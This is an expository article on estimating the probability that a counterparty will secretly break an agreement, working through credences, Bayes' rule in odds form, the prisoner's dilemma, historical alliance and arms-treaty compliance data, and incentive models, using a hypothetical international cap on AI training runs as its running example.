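# Estimating the Probability That a Counterparty Will Cheat on an Agreement

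## What it means to give a probability that someone will cheat

The probability that a counterparty will cheat on an agreement measures how strongly one party believes that the other will secretly do what the agreement forbids. Lenders, regulators, treaty negotiators and business partners all form such beliefs, mostly without numbers. Someone who states the belief as a number can revise it by a known rule when evidence arrives, compare it with a colleague's, and check it later against events.

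Suppose that two states agree to cap the size of AI training runs. A training run is the long computation that fits an AI model to its data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Each state can see only part of what the other does, such as the data centres it declares, the electricity they draw and the models its companies release. A state that honours the cap while the other exceeds it will fall behind in a technology it cares about, so each has to judge, before signing and every year afterwards, how likely the other is to exceed the cap in secret. It doesn't help to say only that the other state might cheat, since that is true of every treaty partner. A government that puts the chance at 3% will want different inspections, and perhaps a different treaty, from one that puts it at 30%.

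### Credence in a single event

A credence is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly an agent believes a claim. An official with a credence of 0.1 in "the other state will exceed the cap this year" thinks a breach is unlikely but would not be shocked by one.

Many people are uneasy about the 10% because it doesn't seem to be the frequency of anything. A probability of one half for heads seems sound because a coin can land thousands of times, and about half of the throws come up heads. The two states will sign this treaty only once, with these governments and this generation of computer chips. On the subjective view, though, a probability need not be a frequency. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed understanding a degree of belief through a person's willingness to bet. The official with a credence of 0.1 in a claim would pay up to 10 cents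 for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Ramsey counted ordinary actions as bets too, so a traveller who sets out for the station is betting that the train will run. A state that signs the cap and holds back its own laboratories is likewise making a large bet.

Betting also gives a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its opposite. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer spends $1.02, gets back $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

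Credences can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the official gives 5% to a breach at a hidden data centre and 7% to a breach by splitting one large run into several small ones. He regards the two as exclusive, yet gives 20% to "one or the other". A bookmaker charges him 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if either breach happens, and pays him 5 and 7 cents for $1 tickets on the separate breaches. The official loses 8 cents whatever happens, because if he collects a dollar on the combined ticket, he owes a dollar on one of the separate ones. Yet each bet is fair by his own figures, with an expected value of zero. A separate entry under the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the axioms of probability one by one.

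Coherence of this sort is a weak requirement. An official who gives 10% to a breach and 90% to compliance is coherent, and so is a colleague who gives 60% and 40%, and the betting argument can't be used to tell which of them knows the other state better. The argument also depends on people's beliefs matching the prices at which they would bet, which someone who dislikes gambling may reasonably deny. A bet on cheating can't be settled if the breach stays hidden, so the official has to imagine a referee who knows the truth. Otherwise the official would be estimating the probability that the other state cheats *and* gets caught, which is smaller.

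### Trust as a level of probability

Social scientists studying trust arrived at a similar idea. In *Trust*, a collection of essays he edited, Gambetta (1988) defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent judges that another agent, or a group, will perform some action. Later writers in computing quote this definition most often. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) reproduces it in full, including its two conditions. The agent judges before it can monitor the action, or without ever being able to monitor it, and the action affects what the agent itself will do. Both conditions hold for the training cap.

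Marsh pointed out that the definition leaves out some things that people ordinarily count as trust, including confidence in the natural order (that walls will stay where they are) and trust in people whose conduct has no bearing on the decision at hand. For example, whether someone trusts his bank manager makes no difference when he asks a colleague to post a letter. These omissions matter little when the definition is applied to agreements.

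Higher numbers on Gambetta's scale mean that compliance is more likely, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from a probability of cheating. If a state puts the other's compliance at 0.9, the remaining 0.1 covers both cheating and every other failure to comply, such as a laboratory exceeding the cap because somebody miscounted. One minus the level of trust is therefore an upper limit on the probability of cheating.

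Gambetta also connected the probability with action. He wrote that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability of good conduct is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation" (quoted in Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000, *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*). How high is enough depends on the alternatives. According to Marsh, Gambetta allowed that a party may have to trust blindly because all its other options are worse. Two states could therefore both put the probability of cheating at 10%, and one could sign while the other refused, without either being wrong about the probability.

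Castelfranchi and Falcone quote Gambetta's account of trust as subjective probability and disagree with it. They borrow the economist Oliver Williamson's point that the word "trust" is redundant if it means only subjective probability. Williamson was content to drop the word, but they conclude that trust must be something richer, a set of beliefs about the other party's competence, willingness, persistence and morals from which the probability follows. In their example, a father worried about a young man who is to accompany his daughter asks about the man's character and upbringing. He does not ask his son for the probability of an assault, or about the colour of the man's car. A probability alone does not explain why some facts matter to him and others do not.

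Someone who only wants to estimate cheating can accept Williamson's conclusion and do without the word. The father's questions are harder to set aside. One state might put the probability at 10% because it believes its rival lacks the chips for a secret run, while another might put it at 10% because it believes its rival has the chips but doesn't want to use them. News of a large smuggled shipment of chips should alarm the first state and matter much less to the second. An estimate therefore needs its reasons written down beside it, because they affect how much new evidence should change it.

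### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for revising a credence is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false, so that 10% becomes 0.1 against 0.9, or 1:9. Write C for "the counterparty cheats" and E for a piece of evidence. Then

P(C given E) / P(not C given E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

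The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, calculated from the credence held before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the counterparty cheats than if it complies. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which determine the new credence. To derive this, start with the ordinary form of the rule, P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / P(E), and write the same equation with "not C" in place of C. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is awkward to estimate directly.

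Suppose a state initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. Satellite pictures then show new high-voltage lines running to a data centre that the rival had declared to be small. The state's analysts think there would be a 40% chance of seeing such lines if the rival were cheating and a 10% chance if it were complying, since honest states build power lines too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds of cheating from 1:9 to 4:9. This is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

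Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 rivals in this position, 100 would cheat, and 40 of those would show new power lines. The other 900 would comply, and 90 of them would also show new lines. So 40 of the 130 rivals with new lines would be cheating. Although new lines are four times as likely when a rival is cheating, most rivals that show them would be complying.

How far a given piece of evidence moves a credence depends heavily on the starting point:

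| Prior credence in cheating | After a likelihood ratio of 1/4 | After a ratio of 4 | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 3% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 95% |

A prior of exactly 0 would stay at 0 in every column, because 0 times any ratio is 0. A state that is certain its ally won't cheat would therefore stay certain whatever evidence it saw.

A further item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the odds from 4:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%, provided that it is independent of the power lines given whether the rival cheats. Two agencies' analyses of the same photograph count as one item of evidence. Liu (2018), in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*, found that a range of trust models for networked computers are special cases of this procedure, applied repeatedly, with each posterior feeding into the next prior.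 Some of those models just count good and bad dealings, which suits a counterparty with a long record.

The likelihood ratio also helps explain Gambetta's remark, quoted by Marsh, that evidence of untrustworthy behaviour is never very hard to find, while trustworthy behaviour is "virtually impossible to prove". Documents that describe a forbidden run may be hundreds of times more likely to exist if the state is cheating than if it is honest. A year without incident is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a careful cheat can also go unnoticed for a year. If a cheating state would escape notice in 80% of years and an honest state in all of them, a year without incident has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. It lowers a 10% credence that the state is cheating only to about 8%.

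### The prisoner's dilemma and hidden types

Why would a state break an agreement that it wanted? The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of an agreement that is both worth having and worth breaking. With the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use, and with the training cap in place of the usual prisoners, it looks like this (the first number in each cell goes to state A):

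| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both cheat, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both complied. Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to cheat (4), R for the reward of mutual compliance (3), P for the punishment of mutual cheating (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" (0). The dilemma comes from their order, T > R > P > S. Other writers often set T at 5, which increases the temptation but doesn't change the argument.

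The size of the gaps still affects how people behave. Marsh describes an index of caution that Boyle and Bonacich proposed in 1970, which uses the risk of complying alone (P − S), the temptation (T − R) and the gain from cooperation (R − P). The index is the square root of risk times temptation, divided by the gain, and a higher value means cooperation is less likely. The payoffs in the table above give an index of 0.5, which rises to 0.71 if T is 5. Marsh thought the method simplistic but noted that Boyle and Bonacich claimed various experimental simulations supported it.

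If two states knew that these were the payoffs, cared only about them, and played the game only once, both would cheat, and a credence near 1 would be correct. Estimates fall between 0 and 1 because neither side knows what the other wants. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to model this uncertainty in three papers on games of incomplete information, published in 1967 and 1968. In his model, chance first gives each player a type, meaning the private traits that determine its payoffs. Players know their own type but have only a probability distribution over everyone else's. This replaces an endless regress, in which A wonders what B expects A to expect of B, with a probability that A can write down and work with.

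Two types are enough to model the training cap. An opportunist has the payoffs in the table and complies only while complying gives it a higher payoff than cheating. A reliable type always complies, perhaps because its officials have scruples or its courts enforce treaties. Suppose those scruples take 2 points off every payoff from cheating. This type then gets 2 from cheating and 3 from complying if its partner complies, and −1 from cheating and 0 from complying if its partner cheats, so complying is better in both cases. The two types can look the same to an outsider on the day they sign.

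The probability that a counterparty is cheating is the product of two others: the probability that it is an opportunist, and the probability that an opportunist would cheat under present conditions. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is an opportunist, and a 40% chance that an opportunist would find cheating worthwhile this year, the product is the 10% of the earlier example. Seeing the power lines then raises A's credence that B is cheating from 10% to 31%, and A's credence that B is an opportunist, cheating or not, from 25% to 42%. A will carry that suspicion into next year, even if A finds an innocent explanation for this year's lines that leaves some doubt.

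### A short history, and the order of work

The first work was on arms control, in the 1960s, when game theorists began to model how an inspector with a limited number of visits should use them against a party that might test a weapon in secret. Economists took up reputation in 1982, in models where a firm's treatment of one rival shapes the next rival's beliefs about what kind of firm it is. Computer scientists followed in the 1990s. Marsh's thesis, an early work on computational trust, turned ideas from sociology and psychology into formulas that a software agent could use to decide whether to rely on another agent. Since 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues set out the programme of cooperative AI, researchers have asked how to design AI systems that can reach and keep agreements. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who want to give that programme a basis in game theory, point out that AI agents, unlike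 human negotiators, may face copies of themselves or read one another's source code.

In any field, an estimator first defines what would count as a breach and over what period, then looks for a starting probability in the record of comparable agreements. This step is shaky when no comparable agreements exist. The estimator next considers what the counterparty stands to gain and lose by cheating, and then how it has behaved, bearing in mind that good behaviour may be a strategy. Reports from third parties, inspectors and intelligence services provide further evidence. Some of these methods need changes when the counterparty is an AI agent. Before acting on the estimate, the estimator has to decide how far to rely on it, and afterwards has to record how accurate it was.

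## Defining the breach and finding a starting probability

### Writing down the event

"State B will cheat on the cap" is too vague to assign a probability to. Two analysts could agree on 10% while imagining different events, and ten years later they could still disagree about whether B had cheated. A usable version might read: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, a laboratory in state B will carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations that B's government knows about and does not declare." This specifies the act, its size, the period and whether the breach is deliberate. Changing any of these changes the probability, sometimes by a lot.

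Whether a party cheated can depend on how large a violation must be to count as a breach. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the main naval powers signed after the First World War, let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that two American carriers came closer to 36,000 tons, about 9% over the limit, and that an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both countries broke the treaty if any excess is a breach, but only Italy did if the definition allows a 10% tolerance.

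The scope of a promise also affects the chance of a breach. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July text covered only models more powerful than any on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that trails its rivals might never build a model covered by the July text, and so could hardly breach it, but the September text would apply to its next flagship.

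A party can also keep to the text of an agreement without achieving its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. If state A's real worry is that B will overtake it in AI, A should estimate the probability of that separately, since B might overtake it without exceeding the cap.

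### Cheating, withdrawal, mistakes and disputes

An agreement can fail without anyone cheating. Chayes and Chayes argue that compliance problems often don't come from a deliberate decision to break a treaty for advantage. As Downs and colleagues summarise their view, the usual causes are ambiguous treaty language, a state's limited capacity to do what it promised, and social or economic changes outside its control. All of these could affect the training cap. For instance, a treaty might leave unclear whether two runs on the same model count as one, or a government might lack the staff to check its laboratories.

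Many treaties say how a party may openly withdraw, including the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. *On Compliance* points out in a note that a party that leaves this way violates no legal obligation, though it may weaken the wider arrangement. This distinction is easy to miss in the historical record. Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, in 1937, after its withdrawal from the Washington treaty had taken effect. Downs and colleagues list the ship among violations of the treaty, but it is evidence of Japanese secrecy, not of a breach.

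Companies that write their own safety policies can escape a commitment even more easily, by amending the text. If a company openly drops a promise before doing what the promise forbade, it hasn't cheated, but anyone who relied on the old wording has lost the protection. An estimator who cares about that loss should define the event to include it.

These cases can be hard to tell apart because cheats seldom admit to cheating. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* observes that states have very rarely violated disarmament treaties openly since the Second World War. North Korea offered excuses and claimed to be in full compliance even while it was refusing access to nuclear inspectors. A state that had made an honest mistake would also offer an explanation, so an explanation alone does little to distinguish a mistake from cheating.

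It helps to give each outcome its own probability, totaling 100%. Over the ten years of the cap, A's analysts might give 10% to a deliberate hidden breach, 15% to open withdrawal, 8% to a run that somebody miscounted, 7% to a run that B sincerely regards as outside the definition, and 60% to none of these. For simplicity, they count only whichever happens first. The probability that B will cheat is then 10%, while the probability that the cap will fail in some way is 40%. People who disagree about whether B "can be trusted" may be thinking of different outcomes.

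### From a yearly risk to the life of an agreement

Many estimates come as a risk per year, but agreements last longer than that. If the chance of a breach is p in every year that has not already seen one, the chance of getting through n years without a breach is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk of a breach is 5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of a breach. Adding the ten annual risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts some treaties twice.

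| Risk per year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The formula can also convert a probability over several years into an annual one. An analyst who estimates a 10% chance of a breach over ten years is implying a risk of about 1% a year, and should check whether that figure also seems right.

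The assumption of a constant risk often fails, however, because part of the uncertainty is about what kind of counterparty this is. In the earlier example, A thought there was a 25% chance that B was an opportunist and a 40% chance that an opportunist would cheat this year, which made 10%. In the table, 10% a year becomes 65% over ten years. But if only opportunists cheat, the total can't exceed 25%, however long the treaty lasts. If an opportunist has an independent 40% chance of cheating each year, the ten-year total is 24.8%, because an opportunist will almost certainly have cheated by then. The yearly risk falls over time because a state that has not yet cheated is more likely to be reliable. It could also rise, for example if the temptation to cheat grows. The simple formula is best kept for cases where the estimator has no particular reason to expect the risk to rise or fall.

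### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and the share of them that ended in a breach is a natural starting probability. Deciding which cases belong in the set is difficult. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all of their legal obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could collect the data to test this claim, and note that people often repeat it without offering any. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The starting probability depends on whether we count that record as two breaches against three promises kept, or as two breaches against the thousands of days on which Iraq invaded nobody.

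*On Compliance* concludes that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties. It treats both the claim that states usually comply and the claim that they comply only when it suits them as assumptions that researchers bring to the subject. Most promises are easy to keep on most days, so a researcher can produce almost any compliance rate by counting enough easy cases. The paper cites a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases where a commitment had become inconvenient and the country seriously considered whether to keep it. A record of forty hard cases is more useful for estimating the risk of cheating than a record of ten thousand routine ones.

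### What the alliance studies found

Wartime alliances avoid some of this difficulty because a war puts the promise to the test. Even so, researchers have arrived at very different rates:

- Sabrosky, and separately Siverson and King, published early counts in 1980 that looked at whether states joined their allies in war. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reports that they found the alliances honoured in 27% and 23% of cases. (A footnote in the same work puts Sabrosky's rate at 20%.)
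- Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, compared what allies did with what each treaty had specifically promised, and found alliances reliable 74.5% of the time. Their cases ran from 1816 to the end of the Second World War.
- Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) took a similar approach but continued to 2003. According to Storm, they found that states honoured 50% of alliances overall and 41% of defence pacts.
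- Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, used updated data and several coding rules. They estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that war invoked over two hundred years, and violated about one-third.

The jump from about 25% to 74.5% comes mostly from how a promise is defined. Many alliances apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many don't require anyone to fight. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, obliged the United States to defend members only against communist aggression. So that treaty did not require the United States to help Pakistan when India attacked it in 1971, although a separate 1959 agreement did. A count of which states joined their allies in war would treat staying out as a failure whether or not a treaty required them to help.

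The fall from 74.5% to 50% seems to have a different cause. Storm counts 59 tests of an alliance before 1945 in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data and 43 from 1945 onwards, and lists six of the later ones (14%) as honoured. If states honoured half of all 102, they must have honoured 45 of the earlier 59, or 76%, which is very close to the older study's result. So the two studies roughly agree about the period they share, and the 50% is an average of two periods with very different rates.

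The 14% figure is fragile because seven of the 43 tests involve a single alliance, the Arab League, and all seven are coded as violations. Those seven are weaker evidence about alliances in general than seven unrelated cases would be. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially among alliances of many states, but they attribute the result for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

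The number of violations also depends on coding rules. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, an ally has joined a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Storm points out that a later version of the war data records New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War, which would change one violation to a kept promise. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data also record the United States as having violated its alliance with Taiwan in 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held. The treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". It sent howitzers and air-to-air missiles and escorted supply boats, which would matter to a Taiwanese official deciding whether to rely on such an ally.

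Even if these wars were coded perfectly, the data would leave out alliances that never faced one. Storm calculates that only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested by war, compared with 53% in the earlier period. If attackers prefer targets whose allies look unreliable, the tested alliances will be less reliable than average. The strongest alliances may deter every attack and so never enter the data. The tested cases would then make alliances look less reliable than they are.

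The same problem affects comparisons between types of state. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds violations more likely from nondemocratic states, from major powers, and from states whose power or way of making policy has changed since they signed. Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about nondemocratic states. They argue that democracies look like better partners because they tend to have peaceful surroundings, where allies rarely call on them.

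Alliances are a weak reference class for the training cap, even with a good estimate of how often allies break their promises. Alliance violation rates apply only after a war has triggered the promise, whereas the cap is in force every day. If there is a 6% chance of such a war in ten years and a one-third chance of violation when it comes, the chance of a violation over those ten years is 2%. An ally that stays out of a war also breaks its promise openly, while the breach to be estimated here is hidden.

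### Why compliance with easy treaties says little about hard ones

Treaties that limit arms or pollution look more like the cap, and their record seems better. Downs and colleagues agree that states generally comply with such treaties and that enforcement plays little part, but they argue that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in her district after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music.

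Their argument depends on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many famous treaties are shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the American–Soviet negotiations on nuclear weapons, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it. States had little to gain from cheating on such treaties, so their compliance rates are little help in predicting compliance with a treaty that requires more.

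In a model from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The threat of retaliation for two periods can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the profit from cheating faster than they increase the value of the treaty.

They acknowledge some apparent exceptions. Treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated a class of missiles in Europe and cut the long-range nuclear warheads they covered by 40%, with no provision for enforcement. But it is unclear how much these treaties changed, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. The Washington treaty, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, had the most compliance problems. They quote the historian Robert Kaufman's judgement that Japan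 broke its rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely", and they find it implausible that confusion or lack of capacity explains the oversized ships.

This is the best evidence in their article that demanding treaties lead to more cheating, though one treaty from the 1920s isn't enough to estimate a rate. It does show how a good overall record can mislead. Suppose that out of 100 treaties, 90 require little and have a 2% breach rate, while 10 require a lot and have a 30% breach rate. The overall breach rate is about 5%, and someone who applies it to a demanding treaty will underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

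Records also omit cheating that nobody found. Kaufman thought the United States missed most of Japan's violations at the time. If historians have uncovered half of all hidden breaches in some class of treaty, a recorded rate of 6% means a true rate of 12%.

The depth of the training cap depends on what B would have done without it, so it may change while the treaty is in force. Suppose the cap equals the size of today's largest run, and that runs would otherwise double in size every year. The cap requires almost no restraint at first, but after five years it holds runs to 1/32 of the size they would have reached. Because the treaty starts shallow and becomes deep, a clean record in the early years should reassure A less than it might seem to.

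### The record of AI companies and governments

Promises about AI have a shorter record, and most of it comes from companies. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed it had kept its promise, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero.

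A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the missing 47% is not a breach rate. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights, and the commitment to guard them hardly applies to the signatories that largely don't develop models. Apple signed in July 2024 and had five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the first signatories had almost a year and a half.

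The 53% is also uncertain because it relies on the companies' own accounts. It doesn't show that the promises made a difference, since a company might have done the same things anyway. Taken at face value, the scores show that companies documented about half of what they promised. They may have kept all, some or none of the other promises, so the estimated breach rate is a range from 0% to 47%. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that the public can verify, which would narrow the range.

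Agreements between governments provide even fewer cases to count. The international initiatives that Wang and colleagues list, such as the G7's code of conduct and the commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, rely on companies to act voluntarily. One binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No treaty caps the size of training runs, although researchers have proposed ways to verify one that would. The best reference class for the cap is therefore empty, and A has to use other classes.

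### Combining classes that disagree

Suppose A's analysts have settled on two classes. They judge that shallow arms agreements have about a 5% chance of a hidden, deliberate breach over ten years, and that deep ones have about a 40% chance. Both numbers are rough, and the second rests on very few cases. The cap can't be both shallow and deep, so the analysts should ask how likely it is to be each and take a weighted average. If they think there is a 60% chance that it will prove shallow, the starting probability is

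0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%

The answer would be 12% with a weight of 80% on "shallow", and 26% with a weight of 40%. Most of the disagreement between two analysts might come from this weight. They could investigate it by looking at B's chip orders and data centre plans to see how large its runs would be without a cap.

Averaging the rates for two classes is wrong when a case belongs to both. Suppose that 10% of all treaty partners cheat, and that the rate is 20% among partners of type X and 30% among partners in demanding treaties. The rate for a partner of type X in a demanding treaty can't be the average of 25% if both facts raise the risk, because 25% is lower than the rate for demanding treaties alone.

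Bayes' rule in odds form gives a better answer. The overall odds of cheating are 1:9. For a partner of type X, the odds are 1:4, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. For a demanding treaty, they are 3:7, which gives a ratio of about 3.9. Multiplying the overall odds by both ratios gives 27:28, or a probability of about 49%.

This calculation assumes that the two facts are independent, both among partners that cheat and among partners that comply, but they often overlap. If partners of type X have a higher rate of cheating mainly because they sign more demanding treaties, the analysts would be counting the same risk twice, and the answer should stay closer to 30%. Nieman and Gibler raise this kind of objection about democracies, since a state's form of government may add little information once its surroundings are known. Ideally the analysts would look up the rate for partners of type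 X in demanding treaties, but that class might contain only three cases. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but has a less reliable rate, and there is no formula for how narrow the class should be. If the answer moves from 30% to 49% depending on an assumption nobody can check, the analysts should report both figures along with the prior they choose.

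## Adjusting for what the counterparty gains and loses by cheating

A rate from past treaties describes the average signatory, but B may be more tempted to cheat than average, or more closely inspected. Game theory can help show how much these differences should change the estimate. The calculations below apply to the opportunist from the earlier examples, because a reliable type complies regardless of the incentives.

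### The compliance condition

An opportunist cheats in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But the training cap lasts for years, and a breach by B this year could end A's restraint in every year that follows. Suppose that A complies until it detects a breach and then never complies again, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. The yearly payoffs are the same as before (R = 3 and P = 1), except that the temptation T is now 5. A detects a breach with probability q and keeps complying if it misses the breach.

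B also cares less about later years than about this one. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places today on a payoff of 1 next year. A payoff of 1 every year, starting next year, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today.

By cheating once, B gains T − R this year. With probability q, it then gets P instead of R in every later year. B therefore complies if

T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

B faces the same choice at the start of each year in which A still complies, so if cheating in one of those years doesn't leave B better off, cheating every year until A notices doesn't either.

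With the payoffs above, the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If A is certain to detect a breach, B complies as long as its discount factor is at least 0.5. The required discount factor rises to 0.67 if A detects half of all breaches, and to 0.8 if A detects a quarter.

A must also be willing to keep up the punishment. If A went back to complying after two years, B would lose R − P only twice, and the condition would be δ + δ² ≥ 1/q. B would then need a discount factor of at least 0.62 even if detection were certain. If A detected only half of all breaches, an opportunist would cheat however patient it was, because δ + δ² can't reach 2 while δ is below 1.

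### A credence from uncertain patience

A doesn't know how patient B is, but it can still estimate the probability that B will cheat. If A thinks B's discount factor, δ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, that probability is the share of the range below the minimum needed for B to comply. When A detects half of all breaches, the minimum is 0.67, so the probability is (0.67 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 17%.

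| Detection probability | Discount factor required | Probability of cheating if δ is between 0.6 and 1 | Probability of cheating if δ is between 0.4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 17% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 50% | 67% |

The last column depends heavily on the assumed range of discount factors. The top row shows 0% only because A has ruled out any discount factor below 0.6. Lowering the temptation payoff T from 5 to 4 would halve the gain from cheating, which has the same effect as doubling the detection probability.

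Whether B cheats depends on the detection probability B believes in, rather than the true one, and A may not know what B believes. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to believe in a detection probability of 0.25 or 0.75. The probability of cheating is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second, so A's estimate should be 25%. Using the average detection probability of 0.5 would wrongly give 17%.

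These figures apply to the whole life of the treaty. A shouldn't compound the 17% year by year, because an opportunist too impatient to comply will cheat in the first year, and one patient enough to comply will keep complying until something changes. But A should multiply each figure by the probability that B is an opportunist. If that probability is 25%, the probability of cheating is about 4% when A detects half of all breaches and 12.5% when it detects a quarter.

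The reference classes gave a probability of 19% for the same event. Multiplying that by a figure from the payoff model would count B's incentives twice, because the 19% already reflects the temptations and inspections that parties to past treaties faced. A should instead adjust the 19% for how the cap differs from those treaties. If the cap is harder to monitor, A should raise the estimate, and judging by the table, the adjustment could be large.

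Monitoring can deter cheating even if most attempts to cheat would succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back AI development, where a country that secretly advances must avoid detection for a limited period. In its example, a 32% chance of detection within that period is enough to make cheating no better than complying. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, holding the success rate to 10% would take monitoring about six times as intense. The amount of monitoring is also limited, because a country won't sign if verification costs it more than it gains from cooperation.

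### What a known end date does

The compliance condition assumes that a party that cheats always has future cooperation to lose. Suppose the cap expires on 31 December 2036, and that both states are opportunists and know it. In 2036 neither has any later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in 2036 whatever happens before, neither has a reason to comply in 2035, and the same argument applies to every earlier year. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it holds however patient the parties are and however well they monitor each other.

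An uncertain end weakens B's incentive to comply less than a known end does. If B has a discount factor of 0.9 but expects a 20% chance each year that the treaty will collapse for some other reason, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. B would then comply if A detected half of all breaches, but not if A detected a quarter.

The incentive to cheat depends on whether the parties know the end date. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared language models' behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the prediction that players would always defect. Every game had 15 rounds, but nobody had told the models this. A later version withdrew the comparison, because conditional cooperation can be rational when players don't know which round is the last.

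People who do know the end date usually cooperate for a while anyway. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* describes two earlier experiments with ten-round games, where cooperation started at around 50–60% and fell to about 20% in the final rounds. One explanation is that people need practice to see the logic of backward induction. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of practice by having 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, as backward induction would suggest, but stopped moving earlier after about a week. Around 40% of the players kept cooperating until late in the game even when it cost them significantly.

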